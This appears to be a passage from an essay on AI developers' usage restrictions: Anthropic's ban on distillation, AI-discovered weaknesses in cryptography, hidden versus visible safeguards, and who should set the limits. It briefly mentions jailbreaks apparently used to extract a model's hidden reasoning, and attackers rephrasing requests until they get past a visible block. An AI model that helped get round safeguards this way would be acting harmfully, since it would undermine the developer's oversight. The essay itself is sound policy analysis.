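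The safety argument has some merit because a copy trained on Fable's answers would lack its classifiers. But those classifiers also keep most of Fable's advanced biology out of the answers a copier could collect. The greater danger probably comes from general skills such as programming and reasoning, which the classifiers allow and another developer could apply to cyberattacks.

Critics see a commercial motive because distillation lets a competitor benefit from expensive research without paying for it. The ban on building competing models protects Anthropic's revenue whether or not the competitor is careful about safety. Anthropic says such bans are standard across the industry. It had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public just over a week before releasing Fable, so investors had reason to care how easily others could copy its models.

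Lambert also doubted Anthropic's claims about distillation by Chinese companies, because the company had published too few facts to support them. He had little sympathy for Anthropic if those companies were only paying for ordinary answers in breach of its terms. But he guessed that they were using jailbreaks to extract the model's hidden reasoning, and the distillation case that Anthropic published in September supports this. He also guessed that Anthropic could not fully prevent such extraction without making the model much less intelligent, but nobody has shown publicly whether that is true.

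How Anthropic treats careful competitors is a useful test of its motives. The company says it is worried about developers without comparable safeguards, but its limits on frontier development apply to outside developers in general. Its two verification programmes serve security staff and life scientists. A similar programme for AI researchers with good safeguards would make the safety reason more convincing, although it would also help some of Anthropic's rivals.

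### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that protects messages, payments and identities online. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses also do not affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers.

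Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

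Anthropic had been more open about earlier discoveries. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was already choosing replacements for older encryption methods. Anthropic published further results on post-quantum cryptography on 30 November.

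The companies therefore seem to publish discoveries that threaten nothing in use and withhold the rest. This is a sensible rule, but outsiders must trust an assessment they cannot check. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the companies and the government coordinated their statements.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that people can trust a cryptographic system only after it has withstood determined attempts to break it. Nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making them.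 Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the argument does not depend on it.

Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser in defence of their tests. The same argument counts against their new safeguards if these stop outside cryptographers from using the models to test widely used systems. A safeguard on the model can block a whole line of research, which is a broader restriction than withholding a single finding. The companies did not announce an exemption for cryptographers in their statement.

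A temporary restriction is easier to justify. Adversaries may eventually find the same weaknesses, but even a delay of several months would give banks and governments time to replace the affected methods. After that, attackers could do little with the weaknesses except read messages that someone had already recorded. The companies could then publish their methods and loosen the safeguards. Knowledge about pathogens rarely becomes harmless in this way, so restrictions on it may have to last much longer.

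### Visible and hidden safeguards

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a message in which Anthropic explained why it had hidden the limits on AI development. Anthropic said a visible block helps attackers find the line, because they can change a request until it gets through, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. When it made the limits visible, it warned that users might see more harmless requests blocked.

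A hidden safeguard may make fewer mistakes, but each mistake is likely to waste more of the user's time. In a hypothetical example, a visible filter wrongly catches 100 requests, and each user loses six minutes reading the notice and working with a weaker model, for a total of ten hours. A hidden filter wrongly weakens only ten answers, but each leads a researcher to spend two eight-hour days on bad advice, for a total of 160 hours. The hidden filter would do less harm to honest users only if each of its mistakes wasted less than an hour.

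This calculation leaves out everyone whose answers the filter never touched. Anthropic estimated that 99.97 per cent of traffic was unaffected, but users could not tell whether theirs was, so anyone working on AI who got a poor answer had reason to wonder whether it was deliberate.

Visible mistakes are also easier to correct. On 10 June, Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" and got a notice that the request had gone to a weaker model. By the time the article came out, Fable was answering the question normally. Users cannot report mistakes they do not notice, and outsiders cannot check a developer's estimate of how often such mistakes happen.

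Hidden limits can distort research as well. On one version of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Mythos 5 scored 88 per cent and Fable 5 scored 84.3 per cent. Anthropic could explain the gap because it knew Fable had switched to Opus 4.8 in 20.9 per cent of the trials. If the system had silently weakened those answers, an outside tester would probably have concluded that Fable was worse at command-line work. Academic researchers would have had the same problem when measuring Fable's skill at AI research.

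Secrecy may also be less effective against the people it is meant to stop than against others. Anthropic had announced the policy in its system card, so a rival laboratory knew to look for weaker answers and had the staff and money to test for them. A student or a small research group would have found the testing much harder.

A developer can tell users that a request was blocked without revealing exactly why. Fable's notice gives the subject of the block but not the detail that triggered it. People can still learn something by trying again, but the developer's monitoring systems can detect repeated blocked requests. The developer can reasonably keep its monitoring methods secret, because monitoring does not make an honest user's answer worse. The case for secretly weakening answers is poor in any subject with many legitimate users, because they would get worse answers too.

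### Who should decide?

Developers currently make most of these decisions. They know their models best and can correct mistakes quickly, as Anthropic did with the hidden limits. In biology and cybersecurity, they also have a reason not to block too much, because frustrated customers may leave. That incentive is much weaker for distillation and frontier AI development, where blocking a request can protect the developer from competition. Lambert argues that Anthropic should not build such safeguards alone, and that laboratories and public researchers should share the information needed to design them.

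A government can draw on secret intelligence about threats, make rules for every company in its jurisdiction, and organise repairs that no developer could manage alone. After the companies reported the cryptographic weaknesses, the US National Security Agency urged an immediate acceleration of the move to post-quantum methods for national security systems.

But governments have their own interests. The National Security Agency collects foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems, so it could gain from keeping some weaknesses secret. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the US Department of War labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to give it full access to Claude. A developer in such a dispute may find it hard to resist official demands about what to withhold. When the government restricted Fable in June, it gave the public little evidence to judge the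 decision by. Users in other countries would also have to live with rules they had no vote on.

A shared standard would let specialists debate the list openly and make it harder for one company to attract the users another had turned away. The BioTIER benchmark, built by people who agreed question by question on which biology to restrict, is a possible starting point. But agreement takes time, and a standard would not bind developers who refused to adopt it.

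A shared standard could also make the conflict of interest worse. If the leading AI companies jointly decided who could use their models for AI research, they would all benefit from keeping newcomers out. Independent specialists would be better placed to write that rule, with a way for researchers to appeal. Blocking biology questions usually loses developers business, so their motives for doing it are less suspect, but competition is more likely to make them too permissive.
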